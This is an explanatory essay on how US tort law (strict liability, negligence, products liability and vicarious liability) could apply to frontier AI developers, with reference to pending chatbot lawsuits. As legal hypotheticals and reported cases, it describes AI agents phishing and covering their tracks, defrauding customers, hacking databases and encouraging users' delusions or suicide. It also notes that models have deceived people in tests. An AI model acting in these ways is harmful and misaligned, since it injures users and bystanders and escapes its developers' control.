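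A narrower version of strict liability would cover only especially dangerous systems or capabilities. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, recommended strict liability for harm from attacks on critical infrastructure and from certain high-risk weapons, and for malicious use of stolen or openly published models. Weil's and Porcaro's proposals are also of this kind. Weil's concerns advanced systems that developers can neither predict nor control. This version is difficult to apply to general-purpose models because their dangerous and harmless capabilities share the same weights. A model that teaches programming may also be able to attack a power grid, and a court would have to decide which capability had caused the harm.

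Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* suggests deciding whether strict liability applies based on the kind of risk that remains, who can reduce it and who can insure against it. The developer of an AI financial adviser would not be strictly liable for investment losses, because the remaining risk is that markets will fall, which the developer can neither control nor insure against.

Weil also helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which selects cases for strict liability by the model's behaviour. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals strangers' identities and covers its tracks. The user has done nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name any precaution the developer should have taken.

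The Rhode Island bill would make the developer liable if a human who did what the agent did would have committed a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts also require a mental state, such as an intention to deceive. If a jury would infer that state from a human's behaviour, it would presume the same of the model unless the developer proved otherwise. The bill would help the customer whom an AI sales agent defrauds in Ramakrishnan's earlier example, but not the power company in the misuse example, because there the user intended the attack.

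The narrowest version of strict liability, such as the Future of Life Institute's bill, covers only catastrophes. It would not apply to the programming tutor or most other everyday uses, which should make it easier to pass. But in 2024 Weil criticised a related proposal from Anthropic, under which a developer would share liability after an actual catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice. Weil objected to the best-practice condition, which the institute's bill does not have. He also objected to waiting for a catastrophe, because the damages for a million deaths would bankrupt any developer and exhaust any insurance policy. A company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might get. Weil's second objection also applies to the institute's bill.

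### Courts or legislatures

A court could adopt strict liability by ruling that frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous. Weil believes the evidence supports such a ruling, but wrote in his 2024 paper that treating any software project this way would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation". He does not expect judges to reach that ruling by applying the existing test mechanically. They would have to agree with him about how dangerous advanced AI is, and then extend the doctrine in line with its purpose.

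Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is more doubtful. He told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Factor (f) of the Second Restatement's test lets judges weigh an activity's social usefulness.

Even a court willing to impose strict liability might act too late. Judges cannot announce a rule until someone has suffered harm and sued, while AI developers are making decisions about training and release now. Weil argues that the expectation of having to pay is what changes those decisions. He therefore prefers legislation, which can set the liability rule before the first accident.

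Legislatures also have more freedom than courts to set the scope of strict liability. A judge who classified frontier development as abnormally dangerous would expose developers to strict liability claims for small physical injuries as well as large ones, as long as the harm was of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. Only a statute could set a threshold of 100 deaths, exempt cloud providers or require insurance.

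Some critics of state legislation fear that developers would face dozens of conflicting rules. Weil answers that strict liability avoids this problem because it prescribes no safety procedures that could differ between states. A developer has the same incentive everywhere to make its models safe enough to justify the liability. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids the problem less fully, since each state could choose its own thresholds and exemptions. The bill also applies if a catastrophe harms a resident of the state, if it happens partly there, or if people in the state merely had access to the model. A single state that adopted it could therefore claim the power to hold almost any frontier developer strictly liable for a catastrophe on the other side of the country, and developers would almost certainly challenge that claim in court.

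## The case for negligence

Strict liability for frontier developers would require a court to extend existing law or a legislature to change it. Negligence requires neither, because developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care. Its defenders think it is also the better rule, since it can adapt to new kinds of harm and makes a developer pay only for harm from risks it should not have taken.

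### RAND's primer on the existing law

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) examines how much liability developers would face under existing US tort law if a model caused harm on a very large scale, or if someone used it to do so. It is a 65-page guide for developers, policymakers and other readers without legal training, and it applies each of the main doctrines to AI developers. Negligence gets the longest chapter. Other chapters cover products liability, abnormally dangerous activities and two possible federal defences, the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over what their users post. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, reports substantial doubts that Section 230 will protect AI companies, because the model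 generates the output itself.

The primer's summary, which barnoldlaw reproduces, concludes that developers face considerable liability, particularly if they build or release models without rigorous safety procedures. The duty of care applies to developing, testing, storing and releasing a model. The summary also lists precautions that a developer might take to show reasonable care:

- testing models for dangerous capabilities;
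- training them to limit unsafe behaviour;
- monitoring how customers use them;
- protecting the weights from theft;
- installing reasonably robust safeguards against misuse;
- releasing models in ways that make it hard for others to remove those safeguards.

These precautions help a developer twice, because they make an accident less likely and give the developer a defence if one happens anyway.

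The last item on the list is a problem for open-weight developers, since users can remove the safeguards from a published model. These developers would probably have to defend the decision to publish, for example by showing that the model was too weak to help an attacker much.

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey add that some courts in practice hold a defendant liable for misuse only if it was especially easy to foresee. Leading developers already take precautions against misuse, which helps the plaintiff argue that it was. The developer can respond that nobody has yet seen some of the worst kinds of misuse happen, so they were harder to foresee.

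Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument if someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. The argument is much weaker if the developer blames the model itself, because the developer released a volatile system without proper controls. The law requires only that the general nature of the harm was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted exactly what the model would do.

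A developer sued in many states over a very large harm, and facing damages that could bankrupt it, might agree to an expensive settlement before any jury reached a verdict. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, which weakens its incentive to prevent the worst disasters. Liability also has little effect on a developer whose unusual views lead it to dismiss a serious risk. The primer suggests that legislatures could respond with minimum safety requirements for the most dangerous kinds of AI development.

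Settlements also slow the development of the law, because a case that settles sets no precedent. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable tort claims settle, and that the rest can take years to reach a final judgment. They add that judges sometimes find ways to limit a company's liability for enormous harms because they consider such liability unfair or socially undesirable. A developer deciding today whether to release a model may therefore know that it owes a duty of care but not what a court will require.

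### One duty for every route to harm

The RAND primer mainly describes the law, but Ramakrishnan argues in his 2026 article that negligence should remain the main rule. His central reason is that general-purpose models can do many things and cause harm in many ways, while the alternatives to negligence developed around particular activities or relationships. Products liability, for example, applies when a company sells or distributes a product, whereas the duty of reasonable care in negligence law applies to almost any conduct that creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm.

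He illustrates this with several examples. In one, a developer guards its model's weights carelessly, and an employee steals them and uses the model to kill many people. The developer has sold nothing, so products liability does not apply, but negligence does. Courts have sometimes accepted similar claims over other dangerous things. In 2008, for example, the Florida Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

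A developer can also lose control of a model's weights when it sends them to someone else. OpenAI staff have carried a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. If a developer handled such a delivery carelessly and a foreign government intercepted the model, people harmed by the model could sue in negligence. They could also sue if the developer gave a private copy to an outside testing firm without reasonable checks and a criminal inside the firm stole it.

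Products liability is harder to apply to open-weight releases. It may apply if the developer published the model for commercial advantage, but almost certainly does not if the developer had no commercial motive. In negligence, whether the developer owes a duty does not depend on its motive. If the developer failed to test the model properly and it persuades a teenager to harm himself, the family has a negligence claim whatever the developer's motive for releasing it, unless a court exempts such releases on policy grounds.

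A developer's internal use of a model can injure outsiders too. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that keeps a model to itself but uses it to promote its other chatbots on internet message boards. The model encourages a reader's delusions about his brother, and the reader attacks the brother. The brother never used the model and the developer never sold it, but the developer still had a duty to take care that the model, acting as its sales agent, did not cause foreseeable injuries.

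These examples are a good argument against relying on products liability alone, but a weaker one against strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which can also cover theft and internal use. In *Yukon Equipment*, the Alaska court imposed strict liability for stolen explosives, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would cover a catastrophe whether or not the developer had released the model. Ramakrishnan's case against those rules relies more on the arguments that strict liability discourages uses of AI that benefit other people and that it gives a developer facing bankruptcy less reason to be careful.

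Ramakrishnan concentrates on preventing harm and preserving benefits rather than on fairness between the person who causes an injury and the person who suffers it. He does not dismiss fairness, but he considers both tort law and ordinary morality deeply divided about when it requires strict liability. He also argues that preventing something like a biological catastrophe may matter more than fairness between two litigants. Someone who thinks that whoever creates a danger should always pay for the resulting injuries could accept much of his analysis and still prefer strict liability.

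He qualifies his defence of negligence in two other ways. He thinks courts need to improve the existing rule by expanding the duty of care and letting juries infer carelessness from a model's plainly faulty behaviour. He also thinks any form of tort liability is inadequate on its own, and that government oversight of frontier developers is urgently needed.

### How a court would judge reasonable care

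A jury in a negligence case applies an objective test, comparing what the developer did with what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Choi explains that an unpaid hobbyist and a highly paid expert who build the same kind of model would both have to know the techniques that a reasonably prudent model-builder knows. Neither would have to use research that is not yet established in practice. The standard can vary with the type of work, so someone who cleans training data does not need the knowledge of a person with a doctorate in machine learning.

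The best-known way of making this comparison more exact comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor during the Second World War, struck a tanker and sunk with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and if he had been on board he could have called for help in time to save it. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. He wrote that this depends on three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

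B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the reduction in expected harm. Suppose a developer's model has a 1.5% chance of enabling the $2 billion attack on the power company in the earlier misuse example, and a $5 million monitoring system would lower the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall by $20 million, from $30 million to $10 million. Because that reduction exceeds the system's cost, a developer that leaves the system out is negligent.

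Now suppose a second safeguard would cost $30 million and lower the chance of the attack from 0.5% to 0.1%. It would prevent only $8 million of expected harm, so a developer can leave it out without being negligent. If the attack happens despite the first safeguard, the power company bears its own loss.

A court would struggle to estimate the numbers in the formula. The $5 million system is worth installing if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The power company's expert might testify that it would have lowered the chance by one point, which would make it worth installing, and the developer's expert might say a tenth of a point, which would not. Nobody has enough experience of AI-assisted attacks on power companies to settle such a disagreement with statistics. The burden is also uncertain, because a safeguard that blocks attackers may block security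 researchers too, and their lost work counts toward it.

Jurors do not have to do this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is most useful for showing which facts matter, and a lawyer can argue those facts without it. An email exchange in which a manager rejected an engineer's proposal for the $5 million system would probably influence a jury more than either expert's percentages.

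Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether a jury could find that a developer was careless to release a model at all. Weil expects courts to ask only whether the developer failed to take a precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law already allows courts to ask whether the release itself was careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes Lord Reid, who wrote in a 1951 House of Lords decision that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

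Courts sometimes refuse to ask whether an activity was worth its risks, and driving is the usual example. Ramakrishnan thinks AI is different because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but does not similarly accept the release of a model that may do serious and unpredictable harm. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. When the family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the teenager's suicide, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards.

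This shows what defendants expect to persuade a jury, but not how judges will rule. The Third Restatement allows a court to decide, after weighing competing social interests, that companies have no duty to refrain from making a type of product. If judges take that approach to AI models, Weil's prediction will be largely right. If they let juries decide whether a release was reasonable, negligence will cover some of the cases for which Weil wants strict liability, such as the release of a model whose safeguards the developer's own engineers expected to fail.

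### Industry custom and published safety rules

Because the probabilities are uncertain, plaintiffs will often rely on what other developers do. According to the RAND primer, skipping a common precaution counts heavily against a developer unless it can show that it did something comparably rigorous instead. Cautious companies can therefore raise the legal standard for everyone else. If several of them adopt a new test and an industry body recommends it, a competitor that skips the test runs a greater risk of liability. The primer advises safety-minded developers to publicise their methods partly for this reason.

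A developer can follow industry custom and still fail to take reasonable care. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions. Two tugboats were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners did not supply receivers at the time. The court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a receiver was cheap and useful, and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

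This principle matters for frontier AI because a handful of companies set the custom, and they are racing one another. If every company cut its testing period from three months to one week, none could escape liability merely by showing that the others did the same. The plaintiff would still have to persuade the jury that longer testing was worth the delay.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, in which they state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A plaintiff could use a framework to show that the developer knew about a danger and thought a particular safeguard necessary. A developer that violates its framework is not automatically negligent, because the framework may require more than the law does. Following the framework does not prove that the developer was careful either, because otherwise a developer could protect itself by writing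 a weak one.

Two states now require such documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their procedures for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to implement written safety protocols. As Ramakrishnan points out, the California legislature found that public safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, which is close to the language of negligence.

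The California law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This definition would make it difficult for a developer to convince a California jury that nobody could have foreseen a model hacking into another company's computers. The law is less helpful for deciding which precautions the developer should have taken, because it mainly requires developers to describe their procedures and lets them decide much of what those procedures contain.

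A developer that violates one of these laws may be more likely to be found negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the violation of a statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. Plaintiffs could readily make this argument against a developer that ignored its written protocol against cyberattacks, but not against one that only filed a report late, unless the delay contributed to the injury.

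### Proposals for a professional standard

Choi also defends negligence, partly because it directs attention to the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. Choi argues that rules focused on the technology let engineers distance themselves from the harm their work causes. Choi also questions the common argument that strict liability forces the party with the best information to use it. If developers do not know how to prevent an injury at reasonable cost, they have no such information to use, and strict liability only penalizes them for building AI. Choi accepts that critics who think AI is not ready for public release may want that penalty.

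But Choi doubts that "reasonable care" means much when experts disagree about good practice. Software developers have argued for decades about how to write reliable programs, with little evidence that any one approach is clearly safer. Early AI standards have the same weakness. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework lists broad goals such as safety and fairness, leaves measurements and thresholds to "human judgment", and states that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure the risks. Commercial AI developers, however, are a small community using fairly similar methods, so they may agree more easily than other programmers have.

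Choi suggests that courts judge AI developers as they judge doctors and lawyers. A doctor is usually liable only for departing from the established customs of the profession. Where the profession has several schools of thought, a doctor may follow a minority school even if most colleagues think it mistaken. A similar standard for AI would let developers try different approaches to safety while the science is unsettled. Experts would have to testify about the industry's customs, and courts could still hold developers liable for obviously unacceptable practices. Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), which Ramakrishnan cites alongside Choi's work, also proposes a professional standard modelled on medicine.

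A professional standard would give up much of the protection of *The T.J. Hooper*, because the industry's own customs would largely decide what counts as careful. That seems riskier for frontier AI than for medicine. Frontier developers have only a few years of experience, while doctors have a long record of how their patients fare. A model's victims may also be strangers, whereas most of the people doctors might injure are the patients they are trying to help. If all the leading companies tested for biological dangers in the same inadequate way, someone injured as a result would be more likely to win under the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

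The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin defend the ordinary reasonableness standard in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). As Ramakrishnan quotes them, they argue that negligence "offers the flexibility needed to respond to emerging challenges" while holding designers and users accountable for carelessness. They value the same vagueness that worries Choi, because a standard that does not list precautions can apply to dangers nobody had thought of when judges developed it. But developers may learn what the standard required only after someone has been hurt.

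### Financial and emotional harm

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property well but seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm, a serious gap that Ramakrishnan admits and tries to fill. The customer in his earlier example, defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent, therefore has no claim. Neither does a child whose only injury is severe distress after a chatbot talks to them sexually.

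The rule on financial harm is long established. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's inaccurate accounts, and a lender that relied on them lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan illustrates how badly this rule suits AI with the example of a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying intelligent-sounding things about the market. Someone who loses money by taking the parrot's advice cannot sue the trader. The existing rule treats the owner of an AI model that deliberately deceives people the same way, even though such a model seems very different from a parrot.

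Courts allow negligence claims for emotional harm mainly in a few situations, such as when a person sees a close relative killed or an undertaker mishandles a body. In 2011, a New Jersey court refused to let vegetarians recover for their distress after a restaurant served them food containing meat.

Choi notes that a minority of courts allow claims for purely financial loss when they can limit the number of possible plaintiffs, and that courts have made exceptions for data breaches and professional malpractice. Treating developers as professionals might therefore help their customers recover financial losses. It would probably do less for a stranger whom the model defrauds, who is in much the same position as the lender in *Ultramares*.

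Ramakrishnan rejects the simplest solution, a general duty not to cause financial or emotional harm through carelessness. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users said they were grieving for it, and such a duty might let them sue. A general duty to avoid helping someone commit fraud would also be too broad. A programmer who teaches a teenager to code could be sued if the teenager later used those skills to cheat people online.

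Ramakrishnan would instead define the new duty using criminal law and the law of intentional torts, which are deliberate wrongs such as fraud. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. In the sales-agent case, the customer would have to show that the model's behaviour amounted to fraud by human standards, that she reasonably relied on its statements, and that the developer's carelessness was responsible, for example because the developer never tested whether the model would deceive customers.

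Under the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, liability also depends on whether a human would have committed a tort by doing what the model did. But a developer can be liable under the bill even if it took every reasonable precaution, whereas a careful developer would owe the customer nothing under Ramakrishnan's proposal.

He gives several reasons why judges could adopt the new duty without waiting for legislation. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. Courts have created new torts before, such as invasion of privacy, when the law fell behind widely shared ideas of right and wrong. They have also been more willing to protect people from financial loss when those people depend heavily on someone else's care. A developer also has an unusually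 close connection to its model's misconduct, because it made both the model and the model's tendency to misbehave.

The most useful precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which an investment bank's employee defrauded outsiders. New York's highest court allowed the victims to sue the bank for failing to supervise the employee, although a dissenting judge objected that their loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that developers have had a similar warning, because frontier models have already behaved deceptively in tests.

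The comparison is reasonable but not exact. The bank could have watched one employee whose history gave particular cause for concern, but a developer may know only that its models sometimes deceive people. If it has published a model's weights, it cannot supervise that model at all. A court might therefore accept the new duty for a model that runs on the developer's own servers but hesitate to apply it to an open-weight model.

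The proposal would also leave many victims of AI-assisted fraud without a claim against the developer, because it concerns models that behave like wrongdoers themselves. If a human criminal plans a scam and uses a model only to send emails more efficiently, the developer still has no general duty to protect people's savings, and the economic-loss rule will usually defeat the victims' claims.

Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could also borrow from other bodies of law. If a small business uses a model to answer its customers, and the model makes an offer the business never authorised, a customer who relies on the offer may lose money. Contract law could help define a duty to take care against that kind of malfunction. In another of his examples, a model repeatedly breaks into a company's database without damaging anything, but the company has to spend a lot investigating the intrusion and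 protecting itself. Ordinary tort law gives the company no claim for that expense. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could create one by borrowing from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and requiring developers to take reasonable care that their models do not do what the Act forbids people to do.

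## Products liability and other middle positions

A person injured by a defective product can sue its manufacturer or seller under products liability, a set of rules that mix strict liability with fault. If these rules cover AI models, developers will have to pay for some but not all of the injuries their models cause, even without proof that they were careless. Scholars have proposed several other rules between ordinary negligence and full strict liability, and some commentators would shield developers from most tort claims.

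### What makes a product defective

Manufacturers once used contracts to disclaim responsibility for injuries. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* describes how this system began to break down with the rise of large corporations and mass-produced goods. Courts eventually stopped enforcing such disclaimers and let injured people sue in tort.

The law recognises three kinds of defect. A car has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, for example because it left the factory with a cracked brake line. It has a design defect if the design is too dangerous, for example because it gives every car of that model weak brakes. It has a warning defect if the manufacturer failed to warn drivers of a danger they needed to know about, such as brakes that fade on long descents.

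Manufacturers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, meaning they must pay even if their quality control was excellent. This rule matters little for AI, since every copy of a model normally has the same weights. Most claims against developers will therefore concern design or warnings.

Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. The American Law Institute adopted the risk-utility test in its 1998 Restatement on products liability. Hyperdimensional describes this as a move from strict liability toward negligence.

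The risk-utility test resembles negligence. If a chatbot instructed to please the user endorses the delusions of a psychotic user who then hurts himself, the jury would ask whether different instructions would have reduced the danger without unacceptable drawbacks. It would ask nearly the same thing under Judge Hand's formula for negligence. Ramakrishnan adds that even the stricter parts of products liability mostly cover cases in which someone was probably careless. A cracked brake line usually means that somebody at the factory made a mistake, but the driver does not have to prove it.

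The burden of proof can still affect the outcome. Under California's standard jury instruction on the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, so it loses if the evidence on that point is evenly balanced.

### The chatbot cases

These rules apply only if an AI model is a product. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and it is unclear whether they will extend strict products liability to language models. Some recent decisions point toward extending it. In 2025, for example, a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product.

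The first major ruling on a chatbot built on a general-purpose model came the same year in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over alleged harm to a teenager. The judge held that the chatbot was a product and rejected almost all of the defendants' motions to dismiss. The mother's lawyers announced in Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* that the claims could proceed against Character.AI, its founders and Google.

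The ruling may be narrower than it first appears. Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) reads it as allowing claims about the app's design features, such as inadequate age checks, but not about the chatbot's output. That distinction will be hard to apply to a frontier model. A tendency to flatter users comes from how the developer trained the model, which seems like a design choice, but users encounter it only in the model's output. The January 2026 settlement ended the case before a jury could decide whether the chatbot was defective.

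In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents allege a design defect and a failure to warn, and plead each claim in both strict liability and negligence. Pleading both is a sensible precaution in California, where a state trial court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them to continue.

In February 2026, a judge of the California Superior Court signed an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouping *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI. The order concerns how the courts will manage the suits, not whether ChatGPT is a product. One of the other suits, brought by First County Bank, concerns a former technology worker named Soelberg. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he murdered his mother and then killed himself,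 after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate is suing separately in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused to pause that suit in April 2026 because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims.

OpenAI is also defending a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Families continue to sue, and the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed three more cases against OpenAI in October 2026.

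Even if courts agree that chatbots are products, these plaintiffs will have to prove that the chatbot caused the death or injury. In *Raine*, OpenAI has alleged that the teenager was already mentally ill.

### The limits of products liability

Catherine Sharkey of New York University School of Law is probably the most prominent advocate of applying products liability to AI. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she calls it one of the most promising ways to prevent or reduce harm from AI. She thinks a focus on the product would still leave developers' conduct open to scrutiny, because plaintiffs could point to how a developer cleaned its training data or tested its model as evidence of a defect.

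But products liability requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it doesn't cover harm from stolen weights, internal use or, probably, non-commercial open-weight releases. Courts have extended the rule before, for example to companies that lease products, but those companies still supplied them for profit.

Extending products liability to free releases could make the wrong people liable, because everyone in a defective product's chain of distribution is responsible for the injuries it causes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives away a model which tells visibly suicidal users where to find tall buildings, and a hobbyist who builds that model into a free app. If the developer counts as a distributor despite having no commercial motive, the hobbyist presumably does too.

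The idea of a defective design also fits poorly with a model whose weights nobody designed, and with much of what a developer can do wrong. A developer might test a model too little, or employ too few people to review requests that its software flags as suspicious. A jury would have to decide how much testing or reviewing was reasonable, and an instruction about "alternative design" is little help with that. Plaintiffs in many states can add a negligence claim, but a court may make that claim depend on proof of a defect. In 1998 a California appeals court held that General Motors could not have been negligent in designing a vehicle if the design was not defective.

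The consumer-expectations test works especially badly for people harmed by a product they weren't using. In another 1998 case, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer after someone turned its product into a weapon, because the victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The power company in the earlier misuse example could lose for the same reason, since the model did exactly what its user wanted.

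Ramakrishnan is still open to a strict rule for a few kinds of extreme misbehaviour, such as encouraging a user's clearly psychotic delusions. A model that does this was probably released carelessly, so the rule would seldom punish a careful developer.

### Geistfeld on malfunctions

Mark Geistfeld, also of New York University, believes that courts can keep strict products liability for AI if they return to an older definition of a defect. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) starts from the current Restatement's definition of a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. This definition works for an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to inflate under certain physical conditions. If it does so but the passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned.

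An AI developer, by contrast, states that its safety filter is intended to "filter harmful content", so any harmful content that gets through departs from that intention. Under the current definition, each failure would be a malfunction for which the developer is strictly liable, however good the filter was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises developers for installing safety measures.

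He proposes asking whether the filter performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. He argues that this was the original meaning of section 402A of the Restatement (Second), the provision behind strict products liability. Consumers who have been adequately warned know that no filter is perfect. They might not be surprised if an elaborate trick got past a chatbot's filter once in a million conversations, but they would be if the chatbot gave a child instructions for suicide after a simple request. In the second case, the developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

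The proposal gives injured customers more protection than negligence does, without making developers pay for every failure. It again works less well for strangers, who have bought nothing and read no warning. A court could instead ask what safety the public is entitled to expect, which is roughly the European Union's approach to defective products. Ramakrishnan prefers to handle malfunctions within negligence law, by letting a jury infer from the model's behaviour that the developer was careless.

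### Different rules for different harms

Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that negligence, products liability, strict liability and new legislation should each govern some uses of AI or some types of harm. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI systems as products, to treat them all as services, or to give them all the kind of immunity that websites have under Section 230.

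They acknowledge that this runs against the history of tort law, which has moved over several centuries from many special rules towards a more uniform standard of care. The strongest reason to accept the extra complexity is that AI harms vary so widely. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian raises different problems from a chatbot that accuses a real person of a made-up crime, and the law already has separate rules for road accidents and defamation.

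Frontier models make such categories hard to apply because one model can do many jobs. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer uses an internal model to monitor all its public chatbots for misuse, and the monitor misses a cyberattack. Products liability may apply if the monitor is part of the chatbot product, but only negligence applies if it is a separate internal tool. The applicable rule could depend on how the developer had connected its systems, which has little to do with how careful the developer was.

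Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan, as reporters, are leading the drafting of the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The institute chose to write principles because courts had decided too few AI cases for a Restatement to summarise. In an interview described in Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld said the aim was to work out what existing law would require once courts had adapted it to AI. The interview also covered unsettled questions, including whether AI systems are products or services and how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the businesses that use it.

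The American Law Institute has limited the project to bodily injury and property damage, though it may consider a broader approach later. The principles would therefore not cover a customer defrauded by an AI agent, or a company that spends heavily to investigate a harmless intrusion. Only members and project participants can read the preliminary drafts, and the institute takes no position on strict liability in its public description of the project. The reporters' articles suggest that they will not recommend strict liability for everything AI does. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, and Geistfeld has argued that broad strict liability would make compensation through insurance much more expensive.

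### Treating the model as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for the torts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. Several scholars would extend this rule to AI, so that a developer or user would pay when a model does something that would be a tort if a person did it. Ramakrishnan cites Anat Lior for the comparison with employees. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) considers more generally whether existing tort doctrines can deal with AI.

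The main advantage of vicarious liability is that it covers deliberate wrongs that fall outside the ordinary duty of care. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to catch shoplifters, and the agent locks in a customer who has done nothing suspicious. Negligence law generally provides no remedy when someone carelessly causes a false imprisonment. But a human guard who did this would commit a tort, so the customer could recover under vicarious liability. Ramakrishnan has little difficulty saying that the agent acted intentionally, because it pursues goals, whether or not it is conscious. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would reach a similar result by statute.

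Treating AI agents like employees also limits liability. Employers are not liable for wrongs unrelated to the job, so if an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauded a stranger along the way, the victim might recover nothing. A developer that has published a model's weights would also be hard to treat as the model's employer, because it no longer controls the model.

The rule is harder to apply when the claim is that the model was careless, because a court must then decide what a reasonable model would have done. For example, a model might tell a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If it made up the answer, a court might compare it to a professional who invents advice. If it took the answer from a faulty database, it may have behaved reasonably, and the developer would then escape vicarious liability even though it had supplied the database.

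Some scholars would compare a model's error rate with that of competent people doing the same work. This could work for a while in medicine, but if nearly all doctors come to rely on the same diagnostic model, their error rate will match the model's, and the model will always look reasonable. For other tasks, there is nobody to compare the model with. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI assistant that runs an entire house and accidentally burns it down. Comparing it with other AI systems would require a court to decide which ones are similar enough, and he sees no sensible way to do that. He concludes that courts should judge the developer's conduct instead.

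### Making the developer prove its care

Another compromise would keep fault as the basis of liability but make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. Airlines face a similar rule for larger passenger claims after accidents on international flights. Such a rule is easier to defend as fair than strict liability, because a developer that can show it was careful does not have to pay. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows how it built and tested the model.

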